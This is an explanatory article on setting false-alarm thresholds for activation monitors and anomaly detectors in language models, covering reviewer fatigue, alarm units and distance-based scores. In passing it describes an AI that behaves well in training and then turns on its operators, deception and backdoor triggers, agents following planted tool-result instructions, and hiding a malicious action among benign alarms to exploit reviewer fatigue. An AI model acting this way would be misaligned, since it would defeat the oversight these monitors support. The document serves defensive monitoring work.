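# Setting alarm thresholds for activation monitors when legitimate inputs change

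## What an activation monitor is and what its threshold decides

An activation monitor reads the internal states of a neural network as it runs and gives each input or output a suspicion score. Researchers have built such monitors for large language models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training (jailbreaks), and deception by the model. When a score passes a fixed value, called the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and either a person has to review the case or the system blocks it.

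The operator usually sets the threshold using a small collection of inputs known to be harmless, picking a value that, for example, only one in a hundred of their scores exceeds. After deployment, the harmless inputs change. People ask harder questions, paste in whole code repositories, or bring problems from a field that the collection never covered. The share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm can then become several times larger.

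### From activations to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the activations. The model computes them anyway, so a monitor that reads them adds very little to the cost of running the model, whereas a second language model reading every conversation could double that cost.

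Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a typical design from Google DeepMind's work on spotting cyberattack requests. They fix one layer near the middle of the model and take the activations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of the n tokens in a prompt. A learned list of weights, w, turns each token's activations into a single number, and the simplest monitor averages those numbers:

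score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

This last step is called pooling. Other ways to pool include taking the maximum over all tokens, the highest average over any short window of neighbouring tokens, or a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations (an attention probe). Some monitors skip pooling and read only one token. The monitors in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) read the last token of the prompt, while those in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) read the last token of the model's reply.

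The pooling method determines how the score changes as inputs get longer. Suppose one token in a ten-token prompt scores 5 and the other nine score 0. The average is 0.5 and the maximum is 5. Adding ninety more tokens that score 0 lowers the average to 0.05 but leaves the maximum at 5, so averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Taking the maximum avoids this, but every extra token is another chance for a stray high score, and added text can never lower the maximum, so long harmless documents tend to score closer to the threshold.

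### Probes and anomaly monitors

A probe is an activation monitor trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless cases. Training adjusts the probe's weights to separate the two groups. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, train theirs on attack prompts that security experts wrote and labelled, on ordinary user traffic, and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

The builder of an anomaly monitor fits it only to a trusted set of examples known to be harmless, and the monitor scores how far a new case departs from them. The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) is a very simple example. It finds the direction along which the activations of safe prompts vary most, then scores a new prompt by how far its activations point away from that direction.

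Where good labels exist, the probe is the better tool. Chen and colleagues compared linear probes with anomaly monitors on the same models. On the five larger models, the probe reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 0.97 to 0.99, against 0.90 to 0.94 for the best anomaly monitor on each model. The difference was larger in the share of unsafe cases caught at a 5% false alarm rate, which was 91% to 96% for the probe and 46% to 73% for the best anomaly monitor.

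Some monitors are fitted to harmless data alone, mostly because labelled examples of harm cannot cover every failure. Chen and colleagues point to new jailbreaks and new categories of harm, which a probe's training data cannot contain in advance. Other failures have not happened yet, so the training data contain no examples of them. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes an AI system that behaves well throughout training because that serves its own ends, then turns on its operators once it judges that it can succeed. Some failures are so rare in training, and so harmful afterwards, that developers cannot wait to collect examples. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, call this the online setting, in which the monitor has to catch the bad behaviour the first time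 it occurs.

Sometimes transcripts exist but reliable labels for them don't. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. For example, if a model plays a deceitful character because a prompt told it to, a labeller could call that deception or obedience, and a probe trained on such cases will learn whichever label was chosen.

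### What the threshold decides

In an invented example, an activation monitor scores ten cases, five harmless and five bad, and raises an alarm for any score above 5.5. A "case" is whatever a single alarm applies to, which might be a message, a conversation or an AI agent's whole task.

| Case | Truth | Score | Alarm above 5.5? | Score plus 2 | Alarm above 5.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | 1 | no | 3 | no |
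| B | harmless | 2 | no | 4 | no |
| C | harmless | 3 | no | 5 | no |
| D | bad | 4 | no | 6 | yes |
| E | harmless | 5 | no | 7 | yes |
| F | bad | 6 | yes | 8 | yes |
| G | harmless | 7 | yes | 9 | yes |
| H | bad | 8 | yes | 10 | yes |
| I | bad | 9 | yes | 11 | yes |
| J | bad | 10 | yes | 12 | yes |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. With the original scores, only G does, so the rate is 1 in 5, or 20%. The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm. F, H, I and J do, so it is 80%. Both rates depend on the threshold as well as the monitor. A threshold of 7.5 would give a false-positive rate of 0% and a detection rate of 60%, and a threshold of 3.5 would give 40% and 100%.

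AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The table has five bad cases and five harmless ones, which make 25 pairs. Among the bad cases, D outscores three harmless cases, F outscores four, and H, I and J each outscore all five. The bad case therefore scores higher in 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

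If every score rises by 2, each pair keeps its order, so AUROC is still 0.88. But D and E now score above the threshold, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40% and raises the detection rate to 100%. Because nearly all cases in real traffic are harmless, doubling the false-positive rate nearly doubles the number of alarms to review. Raising the threshold by 2 as well, to 7.5, restores the original rates of 20% and 80%. This is a threshold shift, in which harmless and bad scores move together and keep their ranking, so only the threshold needs to change.

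*SpecGuard* (2026) reports something close to this in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour. The detector measures how often a large model accepts tokens drafted by a smaller one, rather than measuring activations, and treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. On clean inputs, the rate averages about 0.83 for school mathematics problems and 0.68 for news summaries. A threshold that suits the mathematics problems would therefore flag many clean summaries, even though the detector separates triggered from clean summaries with an AUROC of 0.874.

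A worse outcome is ranking collapse, where the monitor no longer tends to score bad cases above harmless ones and no choice of threshold can fix the problem. If the harmless cases in the table gain 4 points and the bad ones gain nothing, the harmless scores become 5, 6, 7, 9 and 11, against 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 for the bad cases, and AUROC falls to 0.48. At the old threshold, 80% of the harmless cases and 80% of the bad cases raise an alarm, so an alarm doesn't indicate whether a case is bad. Raising the threshold to 9.5 brings the false-positive rate back to 20%, but also lowers the detection rate to 20%.

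A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, even when inputs have not shifted, because it averages over many thresholds that would raise too many false alarms for any operator to use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read planted instructions in its tool results. The probe ranked individual runs with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent went on to follow the planted instructions.

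### The trusted set and the calibration set

An anomaly monitor requires two separate sets of harmless examples: a trusted set for fitting the score and a calibration set for choosing the alarm threshold. The sets are kept separate because a monitor tends to score the examples it was fitted to as more typical than new ones, so a threshold based on those scores would be too low.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) write the score of an input x as s(x; R), where R is the reference data used to build the detector. The threshold depends on both R and the calibration set C. Changing C moves the threshold without affecting any scores, but changing R changes the scores themselves, so the threshold has to be recalculated. The same is true of a probe, where R is the labelled training data. An operator can therefore replace a stale calibration set by scoring new harmless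 inputs, while replacing stale reference data requires refitting the monitor.

The prompts used to set a threshold can be separate from a detector's reference data without being fully independent of it. In one study, a detector compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. The researchers set its threshold on 200 other harmless prompts, after removing any already in the bank. But those 200 came from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions that had also supplied part of the bank. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless inputs flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

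### The forms of benign shift

The move from Dolly to real users is an example of benign shift, which is a change in the distribution of harmless inputs, or in the model that processes them, that involves no misconduct. Benign shift takes several forms, which often occur together.

- Harder questions. Johnston and colleagues fitted anomaly monitors to questions from the easiest quarter of their datasets and tested them on the hardest quarter.
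- A new subject field. Chen and colleagues tested their monitors on HellaSwag, a set of everyday sentence-completion puzzles that was absent from the training data.
- Longer or multi-turn inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on ordinary coding requests padded with code repositories to more than 900,000 tokens on average. They also used long conversations about computer security that never turn malicious.
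- A new prompt format. The trusted prompts of Johnston and colleagues mention one of four personal names, and the test prompts mention names outside those four.
- A replaced model. Duan kept probes frozen while changing the model under them. Storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely hurt the probes, but further training of the model often did.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction for image classifiers between covariate shift, where inputs look different but keep their correct label (a cartoon cat is still a cat), and semantic shift, where inputs belong to a new class. For a safety monitor, the relevant label is "harmless". A chemistry question after months of history questions may be new in every other respect and still be harmless.

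### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

An anomaly monitor has only a trusted set for comparison, so it can measure only how unfamiliar an input is. Chen and colleagues concede that harmless inputs may get high scores if the training data underrepresent their kind. When they added two new harmless fields to the test, the AUROC of one of their monitors was between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning a harmful input was more likely than not to score lower than a harmless one.

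A high score doesn't prove that an input is harmful, and an unfamiliar input can also get a low score. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Distance in the classifier's activations separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task hadn't required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Probes have a similar problem. Their weights are fitted to particular harmful and harmless examples, and training puts little constraint on the score of an input unlike any of them.

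The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, had a more ambitious aim when it proposed this line of work in 2022. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms. A model can process a strange input in its normal way, or produce an ordinary-looking answer for an abnormal reason. A monitor that detected only abnormal reasons would ignore benign shift. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) pursue the same aim in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by testing how far trusted examples can account for a given output. But researchers have not agreed on what counts as a "reason", and a distance between activations mixes how unusual the input is with how unusual the processing is.

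One experiment shows how easily detecting an unfamiliar input can be confused with detecting faulty reasoning. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. An anomaly monitor fitted to Alice's easy questions has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, all of which are new to it. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the name alone was enough to identify Bob's questions, so they replaced the pair with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. In one of their models, detection then got worse or failed to improve on every dataset but one, and in many cases it got much worse. Some of the earlier success at detecting faulty reasoning probably came from detecting an unfamiliar name.

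The score alone is not enough to determine whether an unfamiliar input is harmless. That also requires a description of how the inputs have changed, fresh examples known to be harmless, a few labelled bad cases, or a person's review of the input.

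## Deciding how many false alarms are affordable

Reviewing an alarm takes someone's time, so before choosing a threshold, an operator can work out how many false alarms reviewers have time to check. To do this, the operator needs the number of cases scored each day, the time one review takes and the hours reviewers have available.

### From a rate to a workload

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are bad, and its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 8 of the 10 bad requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so only one alarm in 1,251 is true. At three minutes per review, the day's alarms take 500 hours to review, which is six hours of work each for more than 80 people.

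| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 50 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | 500 |
| 15% | 150,000 | 8 | 0.005% | 7,500 |

Detection is 80% in every row of the table. Reaching the first row would require a better monitor, because raising the threshold on the same monitor would also lower its detection rate. Benign shift alone could produce the last row, if the scores of harmless requests rise while the threshold and the scores of bad requests stay the same.

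The number of alarms reviewers can handle determines the highest acceptable false-positive rate. Five people reviewing for six hours a day can handle 600 alarms. Eight of those are true, which leaves room for 592 false alarms among 999,990 benign inputs, a rate of 0.059%. The papers by Gao and by Chen and colleagues both report detection at a 5% false-positive rate, which here would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day. The operator also needs to leave room for benign shift. If shift could triple the rate before anyone notices, the operator should start at about 0.02%.

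The phrase "false alarm rate" can be confusing because some writers use it for the share of alarms that are false. Statisticians call the expected value of that share the false discovery rate, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes it as the fraction of investigation effort that is wasted. In the example, the false-positive rate is 1%, but 99.9% of alarms are false. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, only 1.2% of the same monitor's alarms would be false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% to 58% of the alarms from several agent monitors were false on benchmark data. The share would be higher in live traffic if unsafe runs are rarer there.

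### Axelsson's argument

This reasoning comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition it tests for is.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day. Two thirds of its alarms are true if it catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are true even with perfect detection. The share of alarms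 that are true therefore depends much less on the detection rate than on the false-positive rate.

Axelsson compared this target with published test results. The detectors classed as anomaly detection had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also suspected that a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, had made detectors look better than they were, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the harmless background traffic did not. The evaluation would then have missed any false alarms caused by new but harmless activity, which is the problem of benign shift. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base-rate limit among the main causes of alert fatigue.

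### How reviewers respond to many false alarms

Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a detector well before half its alarms were false, but had to rely on studies of power stations and factories. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested the idea on 51 volunteers, who judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they escalated, but the median participant in the second group was right in only 33% of escalations, compared with 80% in the first. The second group also took longer over each alarm, averaging 21.4 seconds compared with 15.6. The calculation above assumes a fixed time per review, so it may underestimate the review time needed when the false-positive rate is high.

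That experiment lasted less than an hour, and its worse condition was far milder than any row of the table above. An earlier study of phishing emails did find a loss of detection at a 99% false alarm share. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a closer test of frequent alarms, using a coding agent that by default asked users to approve its actions. Researchers replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and the 1,053 paid testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

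Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this inattention "approval fatigue". The company ran the study on its own product while arguing for an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may pay less attention to an alarm that seldom matters than to a question that often does.

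A reviewer's total workload may matter less than how many alarms arrive together and how often they repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied computer reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled had no clear effect, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months. These are correlations, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes right, but the results suggest that grouping repeated alarms about one case could help.

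Security staff also respond to false alarms by switching off automatic defences. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target, where staff ignored an alarm from software that had detected the malware. They had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. The paper's interviews with 21 security practitioners found that many supposed false positives were "benign triggers", where an alarm correctly matches its rule but the activity has a legitimate explanation. An anomaly monitor's alarms are similar when legitimate inputs change, because the new inputs really are unfamiliar. Evidence on how much false positives trouble analysts is mixed, and an earlier interview study found that analysts did not consider them a major problem.

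If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of cases and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When that number was 25, sending all 125 test actions for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data on real people. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones that also raise alarms.

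An operator can measure its own reviewers' limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk and adding known bad cases to the queue to see how many of them the reviewers catch.

### The alarm unit

A false-positive rate also needs a unit. If an AI agent takes ten steps to complete a task and the monitor scores every step, a 5% rate per step is not a 5% rate per task. Let p be the chance that one harmless step raises an alarm, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that none raises an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

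1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao calculates that if each opportunity has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 22.6% over five opportunities, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. If the false alarm budget is set per step when it should cover the whole sequence, collecting more test data on single steps can't correct it.

Steps in the same task are seldom independent. An unfamiliar topic, for example, may raise the score of every step. Gao shows that without independence, n steps that each have a false-alarm rate of p can give a rate per task anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). The rate is p when the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, and np when no task has more than one alarm. For p = 5% and ten steps, the range is 5% to 50%.

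The false alarm rate per task is at most the sum of the rates at each step. To keep it at or below 5% over ten steps, the operator can therefore allow 0.5% per step, however the steps depend on each other. If the steps were independent, the operator could allow only slightly more, 0.51%. The operator can also take the highest score in each task and set the threshold directly on those maxima, as Gao does.

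The false alarm budget assumes a certain task length. If tasks grow from ten steps to forty, a false alarm rate of 0.5% per independent step means that 18% of tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, even though no single step looks more suspicious than before. An operator who tracks only the rate per step would miss this benign shift.

Larger units also need stricter thresholds, which can lower detection. Gao regrouped the scores of a monitor that reads text so that each unit was either one attempt at a task or ten, and set a new threshold for each grouping at a 5% false-alarm budget. The monitor detected 36% of bad cases with one-attempt units and 5% with ten-attempt units. These figures rest on only 14 and 38 bad cases, respectively, and regrouping changed which cases counted as bad.

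The unit for counting false alarms should be whatever gets one review or one block. If a reviewer opens a whole conversation and sees all its alarms together, the unit is the conversation. If the system blocks messages one at a time, the unit is the message, though a user may care more about the chance of losing an afternoon's work.

### A cap or a cost

With the unit fixed, an operator can state the goal in two ways. The first is to maximise the detection rate (TPR) while keeping the false-positive rate (FPR) at or below a cap, α:

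maximise TPR, subject to FPR ≤ α

The cap can come from review capacity, like the 0.059% above. The second way puts a price on each kind of error and minimises the expected cost per case:

c_FP(1 − π)FPR + c_FN·π(1 − TPR)

Here π is the share of requests that are bad, c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, and c_FN is the cost of missing a bad request. The first term is the expected cost of false alarms per request, and the second is the expected cost of misses. If π is 0.00001, a review costs $3, each miss costs $10,000, and the monitor has a 1% false-positive rate and detects 80% of bad requests, the terms come to about 3 cents and 2 cents. At a million requests a day, the total is about $50,000 a day.

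Unlike the cap, the cost version lets an operator judge, for example, whether hiring another reviewer would pay for itself. But operators seldom know π or c_FN well, and errors in either can change the chosen threshold a lot. The cost version also needs the detection rate at each threshold, which an operator cannot estimate without examples of bad cases. An operator whose anomaly monitor was fitted and tested only on harmless data therefore has to use the cap. Gao also uses a cap, not having measured the cost of a false review or block.

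Both formulas, as written, leave out reviewer fatigue. Turan set the penalty for letting through the most dangerous actions at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm. On a deliberately difficult set of actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a person, which was less safe in the fatigue simulation than sending fewer actions. An operator can combine the two approaches by minimising the penalty only among thresholds that produce no more alarms than reviewers can keep up with.

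### What an alarm triggers

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. The table below gives the daily cost of four responses at four thresholds for the same million requests, assuming each missed bad case costs $10,000. The prices and detection rates are invented.

| Response and cost per false alarm | FPR 0.01%, TPR 40% | FPR 0.1%, TPR 60% | FPR 1%, TPR 80% | FPR 10%, TPR 95% | Cheapest FPR |
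|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry, $0.01 | $60,001 | $40,010 | $20,100 | $6,000 | 10% |
| Second automated check, $0.50 | $60,050 | $40,500 | $25,000 | $55,000 | 1% |
| Human review, $3 | $60,300 | $43,000 | $50,000 | $305,000 | 0.1% |
| Block, $30 | $63,000 | $70,000 | $320,000 | $3,005,000 | 0.01% |

The same monitor has a different best threshold for each response to an alarm. The table overstates the benefit of log entries, because it assumes that every true alarm prevents the whole loss, and a log entry prevents nothing until someone acts on it. But even if logging prevented only a tenth of the loss, the 10% threshold would still be the cheapest of the four.

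The human review row shows why the average alarm is a poor guide for setting the threshold. Reviewing a case is worthwhile if its chance of being bad exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), which here is about 1 in 3,300. Lowering the threshold to go from a 0.1% false-positive rate to 1% adds 9,000 false alarms and only 2 true ones. Just one in 4,501 of these added alarms is true, so reviewing them costs more than it saves, even though the average across all alarms at the 1% rate is one in 1,251. If there were 100 bad requests a day instead of 10, the added alarms would be worth reviewing, and 1% would become the cheapest rate.

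The cheapest threshold can produce more alarms than reviewers can handle. The 0.1% threshold produces 1,006 alarms a day, but five reviewers can handle only 600, so only the strictest of the four thresholds is within their capacity. The operator could also hire more reviewers or add an automated second check before human review, as some production systems do.

A system can combine several responses to alarms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to an automated policy and reserving human review for actions that are high-impact or hard to undo. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and when it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An operator can tolerate more false blocks when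 each one causes only a detour, because a detour does much less harm than ending the task.

### Who bears the false alarms

The operator pays for reviews triggered by false alarms, but a false block mainly harms a user who did nothing wrong. That user loses an answer or a piece of work and may have no way to appeal. An operator that counts only its own costs will therefore underestimate the harm of false blocks and block too often.

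False blocks may also fall mostly on a few people. Suppose 2% of requests come from security researchers, whose legitimate questions resemble attacks, and the monitor flags 30% of their requests but only about 0.4% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is then about 1%, which is on target, but the researchers receive 60% of the false alarms. If alarms are independent, a researcher who sends 20 requests a day is almost certain to be blocked at least once that day, while another user who sends 20 has about an 8% chance.

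In Gao's tests of agents working in different software environments, a text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.67% overall but 14.29% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the Slack rate is very uncertain.

An operator can instead require every group's false-positive rate to stay under the cap, or give groups separate thresholds. Both approaches need enough harmless examples to estimate each group's rate, and Gao didn't have enough for several environments. New kinds of legitimate use are especially hard to protect because they start as a small share of traffic. If a new field makes up 0.5% of requests and the monitor flags 40% of that field's requests, the overall false-positive rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points.

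## Scoring an input by its distance from a trusted set

Whether a benign shift in inputs pushes false alarms over budget depends partly on how the monitor computes its score. An anomaly monitor can measure an input's distance from the trusted set in several ways, and each gives high scores to somewhat different harmless inputs.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure would be the straight-line distance from the average trusted activation. It works badly because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a gap of 3 may be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Mahalanobis distance measures each gap relative to the spread of the trusted examples:

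D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new input's list of activations, and μ is the average over the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how pairs of them vary together. If two uncorrelated directions have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a gap of 3 between x and μ adds 9 to the squared distance in the first and 0.09 in the second.

The builder has to estimate Σ from the trusted set, which is hard when there are thousands of activations. For 4,096 activations, Σ contains more than eight million distinct numbers. If there are no more trusted examples than activations, the examples do not vary in at least one direction, and Σ⁻¹ does not exist. With a few more examples, it exists but is unreliable. Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution in 100 directions and the trusted set has 200 examples. The average squared distance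 is then 99.5 for the examples used in fitting, but about 204 for new examples from the same source. With 2,000 trusted examples, the average for new examples falls to about 105. This gap between fitted and new examples is one reason to set the threshold on a separate calibration set.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix Σ̂ with a simpler one that treats every direction alike:

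Σ_shrunk = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λvI

In this formula, v is the average variance across directions, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose v is 1 but the trusted examples have a variance of 0.01 in one direction. Without shrinkage, a gap of 0.3 in that direction adds 9 to the squared distance. With λ = 0.05, the variance becomes 0.0595 and the same gap adds about 1.5. Keenan and colleagues use a shrinkage of 0.05 in the Mahalanobis detectors they compare with their own method.

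Shrinkage matters for benign shift because a narrow trusted set varies least in the ways that later inputs will differ. If every trusted prompt is short and follows one template, the directions that encode length and format have almost no variance, and a long prompt in a new format can get an enormous score. Shrinkage limits that score, but it also weakens the monitor's response to any bad case that stands out only in those directions.

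### Small shifts in many directions

A harmless shift can raise the false-positive rate a lot even if it is small in every direction. Suppose the trusted activations are rescaled (whitened) along 100 directions so that they are independent and normally distributed in each, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of 100 squared values and follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 100, and a threshold of 135.8 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

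Now suppose users start asking harder questions, and the average activation shifts by half a standard deviation along each of the 100 directions. Each direction adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected sum, so the average squared distance rises from 100 to 125, and its standard deviation rises from 14.1 to 17.3. About 26% of harmless cases now exceed the threshold of 135.8. The shift would be hard to see in a plot of any single direction, where the old and new distributions overlap by 80%.

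The same half-step does more damage as the number of directions grows:

| Directions | False-positive rate before the shift | After a shift of half a standard deviation in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99% |

The increase caused by the shift is proportional to the number of directions, while the random variation that could mask it grows only with the square root of that number. An increase in spread has a similar effect. If the 100 averages stay the same but every standard deviation grows by 10%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 19%.

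Real activations are neither independent nor exactly normal, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the rate for any particular monitor. They do suggest using fewer directions, such as only those in which the trusted activations vary most. The research group EleutherAI tried this on Mistral 7B. The average AUROC over a set of question-answering tasks was 0.80 for the reduced distance and 0.87 for the full one. Dropping directions can therefore weaken detection as well as reduce sensitivity to shift.

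### Subtracting a background distance

Another way to reduce the effect of harmless variation is to subtract it. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance for inputs that closely resemble familiar ones but belong to a new class. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) writes it, the formula is

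RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD₀(x)

MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input x to a normal distribution fitted to class k, and MD₀ is the squared distance to one fitted to all the familiar data, ignoring classes. The relative distance RMD_k is MD_k − MD₀, and the suspicion score is the smallest RMD_k over all classes. For an anomaly monitor, the classes could be the kinds of task in the trusted set, such as coding, history and arithmetic.

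Suppose these kinds of task differ in only 10 of the 100 whitened directions, and the class and background distributions are identical in the other 90. Any shift that a harder question causes in those 90 directions adds the same amount to both distances and cancels, so only a shift in the remaining 10 can change the score. For the same reason, the score can't detect a bad case that stands out only in those 90 directions.

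Fitting the background to a broad sample of real traffic would help less with new subjects. A harmless question from a new field would be far from the trusted set but close to the background, so the difference between the two distances would be large.

The 2021 paper reports AUROC gains of up to 15% over the plain distance, with the largest gain on genome sequences. The method has done less well at detecting misbehaviour in language models. Johnston and colleagues dropped a simplified version after it performed much worse than plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary tests.

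### Neighbours, local density and unseen features

Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as one cloud with one centre. If the set consists of coding questions and poetry requests, the centre may lie in an empty region between the two, where a strange input would get a low score. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring an input's distance to its k-th closest trusted example. Keenan and colleagues include a comparison on a classifier trained to recognise 100 kinds of object. The nearest-neighbour score separated similar-looking new kinds from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for Mahalanobis distance.

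A nearest-neighbour score is high for harmless inputs of any kind missing from the trusted set. Adding k or more examples from a new field lowers the scores of inputs close to those examples without changing the scores of distant inputs, whereas refitting μ and Σ changes every Mahalanobis score.

Nearest-neighbour distances are also larger where trusted examples are sparse, so rare kinds of harmless input tend to score higher than common ones. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing densities. It first estimates the density around each point as the inverse of the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, with a lower limit on each distance to keep the estimate stable. The score is then

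LOF(x) = average density around x's neighbours / density around x

A local outlier factor near 1 means x is about as isolated as its neighbours. Suppose arithmetic questions in the trusted set lie about 1 unit apart and essay requests lie about 5 units apart. A new input 5 units from its nearest neighbours would score about 5 beside the arithmetic questions and about 1 beside the essay requests. The score therefore stays low for varied harmless inputs where the trusted set is already varied. But trusted questions written from a template form a tight cluster, and even a small harmless departure from it can produce a high score.

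Another score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on any trusted example. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a writing style. If the trusted set contains only history, a chemistry question will get a high count because it activates chemistry features. But a reviewer can look up which features caused the alarm and may see at once that the topic is harmless.

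The number of unseen features an input activates also depends on the size of the trusted set, even when legitimate inputs haven't changed. Suppose the dictionary contains 10,000 rare features, each active on one harmless input in 1,000. With 1,000 trusted examples, each feature has a 37% chance of not appearing in the set, and a new harmless input activates 3.7 unseen features on average. With 5,000 trusted examples, the average falls to 0.07.

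### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

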